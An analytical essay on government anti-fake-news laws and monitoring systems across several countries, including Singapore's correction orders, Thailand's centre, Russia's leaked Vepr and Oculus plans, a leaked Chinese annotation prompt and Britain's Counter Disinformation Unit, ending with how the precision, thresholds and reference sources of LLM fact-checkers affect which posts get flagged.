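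Kokila Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty, refused to post a correction ordered in October 2024 over her posts about a man on death row. According to the government, she had said that the state schedules and postpones executions arbitrarily and does not carry the burden of proving a drug trafficking charge. Lawyers can check the claim about the burden of proof against the statute book, but "arbitrarily" is closer to a judgement on how officials use their discretion. Six days after the order, the home affairs minister had Meta and X alert users who had seen the posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024). Those users could therefore see both versions without her cooperation. Prosecutors still charged her in April 2026 with failing to comply, as the POFMA Office's *Woman to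 Be Charged with an Offence* (2026) had announced. That October she contested the charge in the first trial of its kind, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026).

### Who receives the orders

CIVICUS Monitor writes that the government has "overwhelmingly" used the Act against human rights defenders and critics, but it gives no count. *The Straits Times* counted orders by topic over the first five years and found 44 about COVID-19, 11 about two ministers' rental of state-owned bungalows on Ridout Road, and ten about a supposed target of 10 million for Singapore's population. So the Act has often served public health, at least during the pandemic. But a count by topic can't show whether the government has mostly used the Act against critics, because it doesn't record who was speaking, and a critic can also spread a false claim about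 a virus.

The Online Citizen's *POFMA and the arithmetic of selective truth* (2026) makes a more specific case for bias. In March 2026 Australia's public broadcaster aired a programme in which Barr made much the same allegations as in his blocked article. Singapore's high commissioner replied with a letter, and ten days later ministers had issued no order. The site also describes nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos with invented stories about the resignation and fall of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, which drew millions of views. Ministers issued no orders over these either, and the digital minister told parliament that Singaporeans would recognise the videos as fabricated.

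The site has a stake in this argument and chose its own examples. Blocking a foreign public broadcaster would also harm diplomatic relations, whether or not Barr was right. The lack of action against the videos is harder to explain, because they were false, widely watched and about the government, and the Act includes a power to act against fake accounts and bots. Ministers have never used that power, according to the official tally. They may have judged the videos harmless, but then readers could probably judge some of Barr's claims for themselves too.

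Established outlets may also get gentler treatment. In a parliamentary question quoted by MDDI (2024), the opposition politician Hazel Poa asked why officials approached mainstream media to fix inaccuracies but did not give other publishers the same chance before sending an order. If her description is right, a count of orders leaves out errors that mainstream outlets corrected after officials approached them.

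### Thailand's Anti-Fake News Centre

Thailand's digital ministry opened the Anti-Fake News Centre in November 2019. Its staff collect claims from the internet, ask the relevant agencies about them, and publish each one labelled true, false or distorted. According to The Nation Thailand's *Fake news on ‘Thailand violating ceasefire’ sparks public confusion* (2025), the centre gathered 1.20 million messages in the week of 29 August to 4 September 2025, of which 712 needed verification. The centre found 693 of these by monitoring public posts ("social listening"), and members of the public sent in 12 through the messaging service Line and seven through the centre's website. The centre then identified 166 items for formal checks and had results for 62 when it published the figures.

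In this system, searching far outpaces checking. The system also leans towards the state's own affairs, with 104 of the 166 items under a heading that combines government policy, public administration, morality and national security. Another 32 concerned cybercrime, 20 health products and other risky goods, nine natural disasters and one the economy.

The week's ten most prominent items included several falsehoods that could hurt people. Two were advertisements, one for a product said to cure thyroid disease and one for a product said to cure sinusitis and allergies within seven days. Another was a report that parliament had voted to declare war on Cambodia, weeks after the two countries had fought on their border. The ministry asked the secretariats of both houses, which replied that parliament had never debated such a measure. Parliament's staff would know whether it had voted, and anyone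 can check their answer against the public record. Officials help the public when they quickly correct a false report of war.

The most widely shared item that week was "Thailand violated the ceasefire agreement". The ministry checked it with the Royal Thai Army and the Ministry of Defence, which said it was false, and the centre labelled it fake. The centre based the label on a denial from the army, which was the party accused, though the army may well have been telling the truth. The officials also said that Thailand had let observers from neighbouring countries, the Red Cross and journalists inspect every site, but they did not cite what those observers found, which would have been much better evidence.

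Janjira Sombatpoonsiri, a Thai political scientist, studied the centre's labels more systematically in *Labelling Fake News* (2022). She searched the centre's database from October 2019 to January 2022 and found 244 checked stories about government policy. The centre had labelled 148 false, 64 true and 23 distorted, which leaves nine unexplained. By her count, 56 of the false stories concerned the economy and people's livelihoods, 48 public services, 25 public health, 11 governance and the monarchy, and eight religion.

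Many of the centre's "false" labels were correct. People had shared stories about huge increases in pensions and cash assistance, and in her judgement the centre correctly refuted most of them. It also rejected a scam about discount coupons from the post office and conspiracy theories about a government plan for the mass migration of Muslims to Thailand. She found that the centre appeared neutral and accurate on non-political content.

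The centre did worse when a story threatened the government's reputation. In 2021 the government raised its ceiling on public debt from 60 to 70 per cent of GDP, and some people concluded that it was mismanaging the economy. The centre published official figures, inferred from them that the debt was manageable, and labelled the opposite conclusion fake. When news outlets reported that Thailand had turned down 100,000 doses of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from Singapore, the centre called this false, citing the foreign ministry's statement that it preferred to swap vaccines with partner countries. Sombatpoonsiri thought the official version differed from the reports only in wording. Her example of Thai Airways is less convincing. In March 2020 the centre denied that the airline was bankrupt, relying on the airline's own statement. The airline had come close to bankruptcy by June 2021, and the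 centre had not updated its entry when she wrote, but the denial may have been correct when it was made.

Her study is good evidence that the centre treats official accounts as fact, since most of the sources the centre cites are ministries and other state bodies. The study doesn't provide an error rate, because she discusses selected cases and did not independently check all 148 "false" labels.

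### From label to arrest in Thailand

Thailand's Computer Crime Act of 2007, which the military government toughened in 2016, punishes posting false or distorted information online. Sombatpoonsiri reports that the country's Anti-Fake News Centre counted more than 23 million shares of fake news between November 2019 and December 2021. The police took action against 1,193 people, and courts had convicted at least 287 by 2021. A post was therefore very unlikely to lead to a charge, which gives the authorities wide discretion over whom to pursue.

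Some of the accused were ordinary people. In March 2020 a man wrote on Facebook that nobody had screened him for COVID-19 when he landed at Bangkok's main airport. The airport's operator said this was untrue and could cause panic, and the authorities charged him and held him without bail for 12 days. Others were prominent opponents of the government. In 2021 Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, the former leader of a dissolved opposition party, accused the government of mishandling vaccination and favouring a vaccine maker owned by the king. The digital ministry and the prime minister's office filed complaints against him under the Computer Crime Act and the law against insulting the monarchy.

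The opposition got much less help against falsehoods about itself. Sombatpoonsiri describes organised campaigns, many allegedly sponsored by the army, that linked Thanathorn's party to the Illuminati and accused democracy activists of plotting with George Soros. The targets asked the centre and the ministry to act, without much result. When asked in 2021 how he would curb such campaigns, the digital minister answered, "I don't know. I didn't do it." These examples suggest that the state enforced the law more readily when the claim was about the state itself, though measuring that bias would take a full comparison of charges and complaints.

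In February 2022 the cabinet approved rules that would put an anti-fake-news unit in each of 20 ministries and 76 governors' offices. Officials would have to get false content removed and publish the "true" information within one hour, or face disciplinary action. An official who wrongly labelled the ambulance post within the hour would still have met the deadline.

### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia quickly adopted severe penalties for fake news, then partly withdrew them. Its Anti-Fake News Act of April 2018 allowed up to six years in prison for spreading news that was "wholly or partly false". The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had said in a video that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they took eight. He pleaded guilty and went to jail. He may have been badly wrong, but the main evidence of the response time came from the police.

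Malaysia's parliament repealed the Anti-Fake News Act in 2019, after a change of government. An emergency ordinance in March 2021 brought back similar offences for false news about COVID-19 or the state of emergency, but it lapsed later that year. The older Communications and Multimedia Act still punishes some false online content, and amendments in 2025 raised the maximum prison term from one year to two. The regulator now relies heavily on asking platforms to remove content.

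In January 2025 the same regulator also launched the AI Fact-check Assistant, a chatbot that the public can ask about claims they have seen. Before joining the queue at the bank, a pensioner could ask it whether the state had run out of money. The chatbot could repeat a ministry's false denial to thousands of people, but it can answer her without collecting other people's posts or listing their authors.

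Indonesian police have publicly labeled accurate reporting a hoax. In October 2021, the news site Project Multatuli reported on a mother who had told police that her former husband had raped their three children. Police in East Luwu, on the island of Sulawesi, had closed her case. They posted an image of the article on Instagram with the word "hoax" across it. They acknowledged closing the case, for lack of evidence, but disputed the accusation against the father, which the article had attributed to the mother. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that even the mildest response on the scale can discredit a true report and the person who made the complaint.

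In March 2024, Indonesia's Constitutional Court struck down two articles of a 1946 law that punished false news with up to ten years in prison if it caused public disorder. Other Indonesian laws on online speech remain in force.

### Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and the Philippines

Vietnam combines a state fact-checking centre with fines and content removal. A 2020 decree set fines of 10 to 20 million dong for sharing false information on social media. Another decree, in force since December 2024, gives platforms 24 hours to take down content that the authorities consider illegal. Prosecutors can also charge government critics under the penal code with "abusing democratic freedoms", which carries up to seven years in prison.

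In February 2023 the Cambodian news outlet Voice of Democracy quoted a government spokesman in a report that Hun Manet, the prime minister's son, had approved earthquake aid to Turkey on his father's behalf. Prime Minister Hun Sen denied it and demanded an apology, and within days the government closed the outlet by revoking its licence. A ministry's classifier would probably treat a government spokesman as a reliable source. If its reference material had included the spokesman's statement, it might have marked the report as true at first and as false after Hun Sen's denial.

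Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and added Section 505A to the penal code two weeks later. The section allows up to three years in prison for causing fear or spreading false news. The military government now decides what counts as false news about its own coup, so it would be hard to design a flagging tool for it that did more good than harm.

The Philippines passed a temporary law in March 2020 that punished false information about the COVID-19 crisis with up to two months in prison, a large fine or both. The following month, police in Cebu arrested Maria Victoria Beltran, a writer and bar owner, over a Facebook post in which she joked that the city had become the epicentre of the virus in the entire solar system. A court later dismissed the case.

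### Turkey and Pakistan

Turkey and Pakistan also prosecute people for spreading false information, but their laws require more than falsehood. Turkey amended its penal code in October 2022 to allow one to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about security, public order or public health. It is an offence only if the speaker's sole motive is to cause anxiety, fear or panic and the information is capable of disturbing the peace. Pakistan amended its cybercrime law in January 2025 to allow up to three years in prison for spreading information that a person "knows or has reason to believe" is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic or disorder.

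As written, both laws should protect people who make honest mistakes better than Singapore's correction orders do. A prosecutor who took their requirements seriously would need more evidence than a flagged post. But this protection can come late. In December 2022 a Turkish court jailed the journalist Sinan Aygül before trial over a tweet about the alleged sexual abuse of a girl, even though he had already withdrawn the tweet and apologised.

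## Monitoring systems that states already use

A fake-news law sets out what officials may punish, but monitoring staff and their software also need instructions on what to look for. Outsiders have obtained those instructions in several countries. The instructions make it possible to distinguish detecting falsehood from detecting dissent, which officials tend to describe in the same words. A system that detects falsehood should let true claims pass, while one that detects dissent needs only a topic, a tone or a list of people, and flags true claims as readily as false ones.

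### Russia's list of topics

In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, Belarusian hackers who oppose the governments of Belarus and Russia, announced that they had broken into Russia's General Radio Frequency Center. The center belongs to Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, and searches the internet for banned material. The center confirmed the attack but said the hackers had not reached classified information. The hackers gave journalists more than two terabytes of files, including plans for two AI systems called Vepr ("wild boar") and Oculus.

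Vepr was supposed to find "points of information tension". Meduza's *A 'Wild Boar' trained by Yandex* quotes a definition of these as socially significant information that people spread "in the guise of true facts" and that endangers public safety. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* reproduces a list of 101 topics, most of which Vepr was to take over from the centre's staff. But only 18 of them come under headings about false information, 15 on the war in Ukraine and three on the coronavirus and vaccines. Nine other topics contain the word "criticism", with targets that include schools, the police and the president. Eleven track public "sentiments" in Moscow, in the regions and across the country. The ambulance driver's post would fall under "Criticism of Russian healthcare" regardless of what the ministry had paid.

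Even the 15 war topics are subjects rather than false statements. They include "Killing of civilians", "Loss of personnel and equipment", "Sending conscripts to the front" and "Mass mobilization". Russia's defence ministry admitted in March 2022 that some conscripts were in Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation that September. A program that searches for these subjects will collect both accurate and false reports, and nothing in the list would help it distinguish them.

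The plans also went beyond what a fact-checker would need. Vepr's designers wanted psychological profiles of the people who spread information, and fake accounts that could join closed groups. They intended to act mainly against the source of a message rather than its readers. The security service, the FSB, had to approve the model of who counted as a threat.

Oculus was meant to search pictures and video. Its training labels included "Putin depicted as a crab", and others covered him as a moth, a vampire and Hitler. A cartoon of Putin as a crab contains no claim that anyone could check. Other targets were photographs of protests, men wearing make-up and the Kremlin on fire. According to IStories, internal presentations listed identifying protest activity as the main goal.

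### Who acted on the Russian reports

The part of the operation that clearly worked in 2022 relied on people. Meduza reports that employees monitoring social media each logged 100 to 300 "fakes" a day in a spreadsheet. They forwarded some to the Prosecutor General through a messaging app for officials, which had nearly 1,000 registered users. An internal report on the first ten months of the invasion listed 169,000 "fakes" about it, 40,000 calls to protest and 150,000 removed posts. *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, gives the number of "fakes" as 160,000.

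Staff also kept a spreadsheet of phrases to exclude from the results of Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. One was "Russian military atrocities in Bucha", referring to the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians. Suppressing results for that phrase could also hide Russia's own denials, so it works better for keeping people from reading about the subject than for correcting falsehoods about it.

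These reports can lead to prosecution under a law passed in March 2022, which punishes spreading knowingly false information about the Russian armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Ilya Yashin, an opposition politician, to eight and a half years over a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha. The human rights project Network Freedoms counted 149 defendants accused of "military fakes" that year, according to DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance*. By May 2024 another group, OVD-Info, had counted 935 criminal cases, but its total includes people accused of "discrediting" the army, which a person can do without stating anything false.

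The 2022 figures suggest fewer than one defendant for every thousand "fakes" in the log. As in Thailand, officials could choose whom to pursue. The centre also nominated news outlets, including Meduza, for the official register of "foreign agents", and the justice ministry added Meduza two days later. Meduza therefore has a grievance against the centre, though several outlets worked from the same files.

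### What Russia planned and what it runs

The leaked files show much less automation than the plans described. In early 2022 the regulator's neural network searched Yandex results for a few kinds of banned material. According to an internal presentation, a human reviewer confirmed 79 per cent of its finds for child pornography and 72 per cent for drugs, but 20 per cent for Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group, and 14 per cent for Islamic State. Older software that matched lists of words did better on both organisations, at 30 and 27 per cent, but it searched social networks, so the comparison is rough. News reports about Islamic State use many of the same words as its propaganda, which may explain the low scores. IStories found no sign that the network could yet detect insults to the president or "fakes" about the state.

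The centre had budgeted 445 million roubles for Oculus between 2022 and 2024. In February 2022 its staff demonstrated a prototype that recognised banned symbols, cut wrists and a masked person, but they showed no results for protests. A year later an official at the centre said Oculus was running "at full scale", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023). It could reportedly process 200,000 images a day. The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches Web Crawler for Anti-Putin Memes, Banned Content* adds that employees had been checking up to 106 images and 101 videos a day by hand, and that the centre had offered 57.7 million roubles, then about $783,000, for the work. Nobody outside the regulator knows how many of the images Oculus flags contain the content it is meant to detect.

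Vepr's progress is harder to trace. The leaked plans gave at least two launch dates, July 2023 and the end of 2024. In January 2026, *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic*, from the Russian news site www1.ru, described both systems as in use. It also reported a claim by Roskomnadzor's head, Andrei Lipov, that AI had cut the time needed to find banned material from 48 hours to six. *The Kremlin is intensifying digital repression*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, also says both systems are running, but puts their effectiveness at about 60 per cent. Ukraine has reasons to portray Russian censorship as both harsh and incompetent, and Lipov has reasons to advertise his agency's speed. Both systems are probably running, since the Russian and Ukrainian accounts agree on that, but how well they work remains unknown.

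Russia has since begun using AI to filter internet traffic. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reported in November that Roskomnadzor, the regulator, had spent 2.27 billion roubles on a filter that uses machine learning and a Russian-made model. Roskomnadzor has disclosed few other details. Leonid Konik, a telecoms analyst quoted by www1.ru, expected such tools to block content by words and expressions instead of by address, and to find people who had copied or quoted it.

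A machine-learning specialist who attended the centre's expert meetings told IStories that total AI censorship was feasible but absurdly expensive, and that several hundred human moderators would cost far less. He was thinking of systems that need teams of people to collect and label examples. A downloadable language model that follows written instructions removes much of that cost, so expense is less of a barrier to such censorship now than it was then.

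### The Chinese dataset

The leaked Chinese dataset with 38 categories is useful because it contains the instructions given to the model. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server, and TechCrunch reported on it in March 2025. *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, quotes the prompt. The prompt describes the model as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and tells it to sort each article for use in "public opinion monitoring services".

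The three highest-priority categories are military matters, "social developments" and current affairs. "Social developments" covers social problems, emergencies and "livelihood contradictions", a broad term that could include disputes over unpaid wages or pensions. The articles that researchers found in these categories include one about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and one advising families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The task does not involve checking whether an article is true, so the pension rumour and the finance ministry's correction of it would probably go into the same category.

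However, sorting articles is not the same as censoring them. The same categories included news that the government wanted people to read, such as a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers. Some of the articles have since disappeared from the internet, but no evidence links their removal to the model's output.

The evidence suggests that the state was behind the dataset, but it is incomplete. The server was linked to Baidu, the Chinese search company, but China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had produced the data, and had analysed only a small part of it. Baidu also sells cloud services, so a customer might have put the files there. Chinese firms sell public opinion monitoring to both companies and officials. In 2013 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that local governments made up 57 per cent of the industry's clients. A company worried about its brand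 would be unlikely to rank military news first, which suggests a state customer, or at least a vendor hoping to sell to the state.

ASPI's *The Party’s AI* (2025), by an Australian think tank, describes the market such a vendor would work in. The Communist Party decides what counts as harmful, and private firms compete to sell the tools that remove it. Baidu's product sends satire and coded language to human reviewers and uses their decisions to train its models further. In a sample of job advertisements from 2025, employers still wanted content reviewers with "political acumen". These reviewers have to guess what the party will dislike, rather than know about budgets or medicine as a fact-checker would. ASPI also warns, when it discusses AI in policing and the courts, that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and the same caution applies to censorship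 products.

A case from September 2025 shows that Chinese censors also suppress statements nobody disputes. During a live broadcast of a military parade, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of the exchange. One WeChat user said his joke about "immortality" never reached the colleague he sent it to. His story is weak evidence of how WeChat's filter works, but the conversation was real, so a campaign against falsehood can't explain why platforms suppressed the topic.

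Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that such systems have a weakness, which researchers call the "authoritarian data problem". When a state punishes dissent, people stop expressing it or switch to puns and code words, which leaves fewer clear examples for an algorithm to learn from. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a language model trained on instructions like the leaked ones would make state control much more efficient and precise, according to Global Voices. Law's argument applies best to classifiers that learn from labelled posts. A language model trained on varied text can recognise some allusions that don't appear in a censor's files, though probably not new code words.

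### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

Britain's unit had a narrower purpose and far weaker powers. Susannah Storey, a senior official, described its work in sworn evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic (*Witness Statement of Susannah Storey*, 2023). Ministers agreed which subjects it would monitor. To judge whether a claim was false, staff consulted news reports and "authoritative government sources", including the department responsible for the subject. They compared the content with the platform's own rules and could refer it to the company, which decided what to do. The unit could not order a removal, and on principle it did not refer posts by elected politicians, journalists or established news outlets.

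The procedure therefore included a check for falsehood, but the complaints are mostly about what staff and contractors wrote down before that check. Carlo (2024), the director of Big Brother Watch, gave the inquiry examples from the group's investigation. A May 2020 report recorded that posts by David Davis, a Conservative member of parliament, were "highly critical of the government". Davis had been questioning the mathematical model behind the lockdown. A "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" included a tweet by a Big Brother Watch employee that linked to a petition against vaccine passports on parliament's website. About 275,000 people had signed the petition.

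Logically, a British AI company, wrote the report that contained the petition. The government paid it about £1.5 million between 2020 and 2023 to support the unit. Contracts Finder (2021) records one of the contracts, worth £361,200 for about six months of "monitoring and analysis services for online disinformation". The company also marked one of Carlo's own tweets as a possible breach of Twitter's rules because she had compared vaccine passports with compulsory vaccination. In its notes, the company wrote that she "distorts facts". Her comparison was an argument about policy, which readers could reject without finding a factual error.

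The Free Speech Union, another campaign group, quotes a Logically spokesman as saying that the company sometimes included posts that were not misinformation or disinformation if somebody could "weaponise" the narrative. The company didn't explain how it decided this. Analysts have some reason to watch true stories, because hostile campaigns exploit them, but almost any effective criticism of a government could be useful to its enemies. Under that standard, the ambulance post belongs in the report even if the invoices show it is true.

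The government replied that the unit did not monitor individuals. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a minister said that it monitored "narratives" and trends, and that names and account handles might appear incidentally. A government fact sheet made the broader claim that the unit "does not monitor political debate", which the entry on Davis contradicts. The narrower claim that the unit did not refer politicians' or journalists' posts to platforms may well be true, and Carlo's examples do not disprove it.

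Twitter found that only 42 per cent of the posts the unit reported had broken its rules, according to Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). The group concludes that the unit either assessed posts badly or knowingly reported posts that broke no rule. Twitter might also have applied its rules leniently. In any case, the figure suggests that a platform can refuse requests from a government that has no power over it. Malaysia's regulator, by contrast, got 85 per cent of what it asked for. According to the government's fact sheet, more than 95 per cent of the unit's referrals after Russia invaded Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation, such as claims that the Bucha killings were a hoax.

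### How the search drifted

Other British teams worked alongside the unit, and their work shows how a search for falsehoods can turn into a search for criticism. The army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information operations, helped the Cabinet Office in 2020. A soldier who later spoke to Big Brother Watch said he had expected to look for foreign propaganda, but team leaders gave him search terms that seemed to come from the morning's newspapers. He passed on screenshots of people who appeared to be British and were unhappy with the government's response to the virus. The Cabinet Office then sent back comments on what to look for next. He said it was "very keen" to hear what the public thought.

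His account is anonymous, but documents support part of it. The summary of a brigade presentation from March 2020 mentions narratives that "question government decision making". Another presentation classed a *Guardian* journalist's posts about Britain's absence from an EU purchasing scheme as "malinformation". The government later confirmed that her reporting was correct.

The Cabinet Office also had its own Rapid Response Unit. In November 2020 it alerted the health department to a *Daily Mail* article that questioned official modelling, warning that the article could affect "compliance" with the restrictions. Carlo says the officials' emails identified no inaccuracy. The department still called the article "misleading" on Twitter, but later deleted the tweet. The unit also wrongly described the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer as a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report that went to 64 officials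 and to counter-terrorism staff in the US government. She had been vaccinated and often spoke about the benefits. The government apologised in writing for the error.

Big Brother Watch had great difficulty getting this information. The department rejected in full 19 of the group's 20 or so freedom of information requests. Most of the examples came from people who used data protection law to request records about themselves. In Carlo's case, Logically disclosed an entry that the department had not.

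This method finds critics because they are the people who request their files. It can prove that officials logged lawful speech, but not what share of their work this was, since people who posted false claims, such as that bleach cures COVID-19, are unlikely to have requested theirs. The department renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth* claims that flagging fell by 95 per cent after the group began its campaign that year, but the end of the pandemic would also have caused a fall.

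### Karnataka and the American research grants

Logically also worked for governments outside Britain. In 2023 the southern Indian state of Karnataka announced its own fact-checking unit, and it later chose Logically as one of the companies to work on it. The Editors Guild of India, which was already fighting the central government's unit in court, warned that Karnataka's would also need to be independent of the government. The Congress party ran Karnataka and opposed the central government, so parties on both sides of Indian politics wanted an official fact-checker.

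In the United States, the dispute was about public money for building tools. In 2021 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, began a programme on trust in online communication. It gave 12 teams up to $750,000 each and later gave six of them grants of up to $5 million. A University of Michigan team proposed WiseDex, which would combine AI with the judgements of ordinary people to help platforms enforce their rules on subjects such as vaccines and elections. Another project, Course Correct, was designed to help journalists find and answer false claims.

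In February 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report that accused the foundation of paying for automated censorship. Their most damaging evidence was a pitch in which the Michigan team offered to relieve platforms of the difficult responsibility of censorship. The foundation replied that it did not censor anyone and had no role in platforms' policies. The pitch shows that the team knew how its tool might be used and thought this would attract customers, but it isn't evidence that an official ever chose a post for removal. Platforms would have received the tool's flags and decided what to do with them, so the project was quite different from a ministry monitoring its own critics.

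The argument ended when the government changed, without a finding about the tools. In April 2025, under President Donald Trump, the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It also cancelled existing grants on the subject.

The committee could demand documents, while the Cyberpartisans had to steal them and Big Brother Watch had to obtain them through individual requests. But all three set out to expose abuse and chose what to release, and they had little reason to publicise cases in which a unit found a dangerous rumour and a department corrected it. Topic lists, prompts and log entries are good evidence of what officials and their contractors looked for. Measuring what share of the flagged posts were true would require the complete log and an independent check of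 each entry, and Russia, China and Britain have not published such logs.

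## Accuracy, and whose record counts as true

Without those logs, nobody outside the agencies knows how many of the posts they flagged were false. But researchers have measured how well language models check claims, and their work also shows how a customer can change what a fact-checker flags without editing its code.

### From post to flag

A fact-checker based on a language model, such as the one Lin and Chen's team built, detects claims, retrieves evidence and reaches a verdict. A threshold then determines which posts it flags.

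Detecting claims involves some rewriting. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a model rewrite claims from chatbots' answers, replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing dates and comparisons. For the ambulance post, a model would have to work out which ambulances the driver meant and what "market price" refers to. If it guessed wrong, the tool would check a claim the driver never made. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, found similar errors in their own test data, where a model had softened "the highest" to "among the highest".

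To retrieve evidence, Niwa's team took the top 30 search results for each claim, discarded those from websites not on an approved list, and kept up to ten of the rest.

For the verdict, the developer can use the way language models write. A model gives every possible next word a score and chooses among the words with high scores. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the scores show which way the model leans and how strongly. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, subtracted one score from the other:

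$$s(x) = z_{\text{TRUE}}(x) - z_{\text{FALSE}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the claim, and the two $z$ terms are the model's scores for the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". A positive result means the model leans towards "true".

The *threshold* is the value of $s(x)$ below which the tool flags a post. With a threshold of zero, the tool flags every claim that the model rates as more likely false than true. With a higher threshold, it also flags some claims that the model rates as more likely true.

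### Three settings the customer controls

A customer can turn this fact-checker into a censorship tool by changing the category definition, the reference source or the threshold, each of which is set by a line of text or a single number.

The definition of misinformation in a contract can greatly change how many claims a tool flags. Niwa's team had professional annotators judge 1,913 claims. The evidence supported 49 per cent of them and refuted 13 per cent. Another 29 per cent had too little evidence either way, and the remaining 9 per cent could not be true or false. A model told to flag claims "that the evidence contradicts" should therefore flag 250 of them. A model told to flag claims "that the evidence does not support" could flag 809, or 42 per cent, although the two instructions look almost the same in a contract. The shares would differ for social media posts, but the extra flags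 would fall on unconfirmed claims, such as early reports of corruption. The rule for unclear cases may also matter more when the tool can look things up. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models with access to a knowledge base tended to return an unclear verdict. A ministry could even define false information as anything that "undermines confidence in the ministry", and the model could then flag claims with almost no evidence about whether they were true.

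Even careful researchers can end up with a list of sources that favours officials. Niwa's team approved only websites that some outside institution had vetted, such as those of government bodies, universities, registered companies and established newspapers. They excluded blogs because readers often cannot tell who wrote them. Among links to official and registered organisations, national government pages made up 30 per cent of the candidates but 38 per cent of those that annotators chose as evidence. Government pages are a reasonable source for one of the test questions, whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. They would be a poor guide to whether a ministry had overpaid for its ambulances, and a list like this would exclude a driver's blog about it.

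*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a detector that sorts texts into six bands, from "very likely true" to "very likely misinformation". It reports the share of texts in each band that were false in a test on 153 texts. The table uses those shares to show what would happen if a customer moved the threshold for flagging a text.

| Bands the customer flags | Texts flagged | Really false | Precision | Share of all false texts caught |
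|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest only | 48 | 42 | 88% | 53% |
| Highest two | 61 | 53 | 87% | 67% |
| Highest three | 79 | 63 | 80% | 80% |
| All but the lowest | 118 | 76 | 64% | 96% |

At the lowest of these thresholds, the tool misses only three false texts but wrongly flags 42 others. A health agency facing a dangerous rumour might accept those errors if flagged texts only get a closer look. But if flagged texts are removed, an official who wants fewer critical posts online can lower the threshold and justify it as caution.

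### When false posts are rare

About half the texts in that test were false. Among ordinary posts the share is probably much smaller, and rarity lowers precision, the share of flagged texts that really are false. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula for detectors of AI-generated images, and it works in the same way for text:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + (1-\pi) \cdot FPR}$$

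Here $\pi$ is the share of all posts that are false, $TPR$ is the share of false posts that the tool catches, and $FPR$ is the share of the other posts that it wrongly flags. These wrong flags are called *false positives*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ministry collects 1,000,000 posts, fewer than Thailand's centre gathered in one week, and 10,000 of them are false. The tool catches 90 per cent of the false posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest.

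- Right flags: 90 per cent of 10,000, or 9,000.
- Wrong flags: 2 per cent of 990,000, or 19,800.
- Precision: 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31 per cent.

More than two-thirds of the flagged posts are not false. Yet the vendor could honestly advertise the tool as 98 per cent accurate, because it sorts 979,200 of the million posts correctly. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. If the vendor tested the tool on a set of posts of which half were false, its precision would also be 98 per cent. To reach a precision of even 90 per cent on the ministry's million posts, the tool could wrongly flag no more than one in a thousand of the posts that are not false.

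The ministry could improve precision by checking only posts that somebody has already doubted, but many of those are also true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests in which users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51 per cent of them true. Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample the researchers gave to another company's model, the second model's verdicts matched 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. A ministry that treated complaints from the public as proof of falsehood would be wrong about half the time.

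Archives of published fact-checks have the opposite imbalance to ordinary posts, because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gathered fact-checks from around the world and kept those with a clear verdict, which left 125,215 false claims and 12,178 true ones. A program that called everything false would be right 91 per cent of the time on that archive and 1 per cent of the time on the ministry's million posts. Qazi's team tested on a more balanced sample, but a less careful developer might test on the archive as it is.

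### When the ministry supplies the answers

A sound test would reveal the mistakes that rarity causes, but it can miss mistakes that come from the reference source if it uses the same source as the tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts contradict the ministry and 200 of them are right. The ministry's announcements are the reference source, so the tool flags all 1,000. Officials then grade the tool against labels taken from the same announcements, and it scores perfectly because it flagged every post they consider false and no others. Its real precision is 80 per cent, and the 200 posts it wrongly flagged are all correct reports of official errors.

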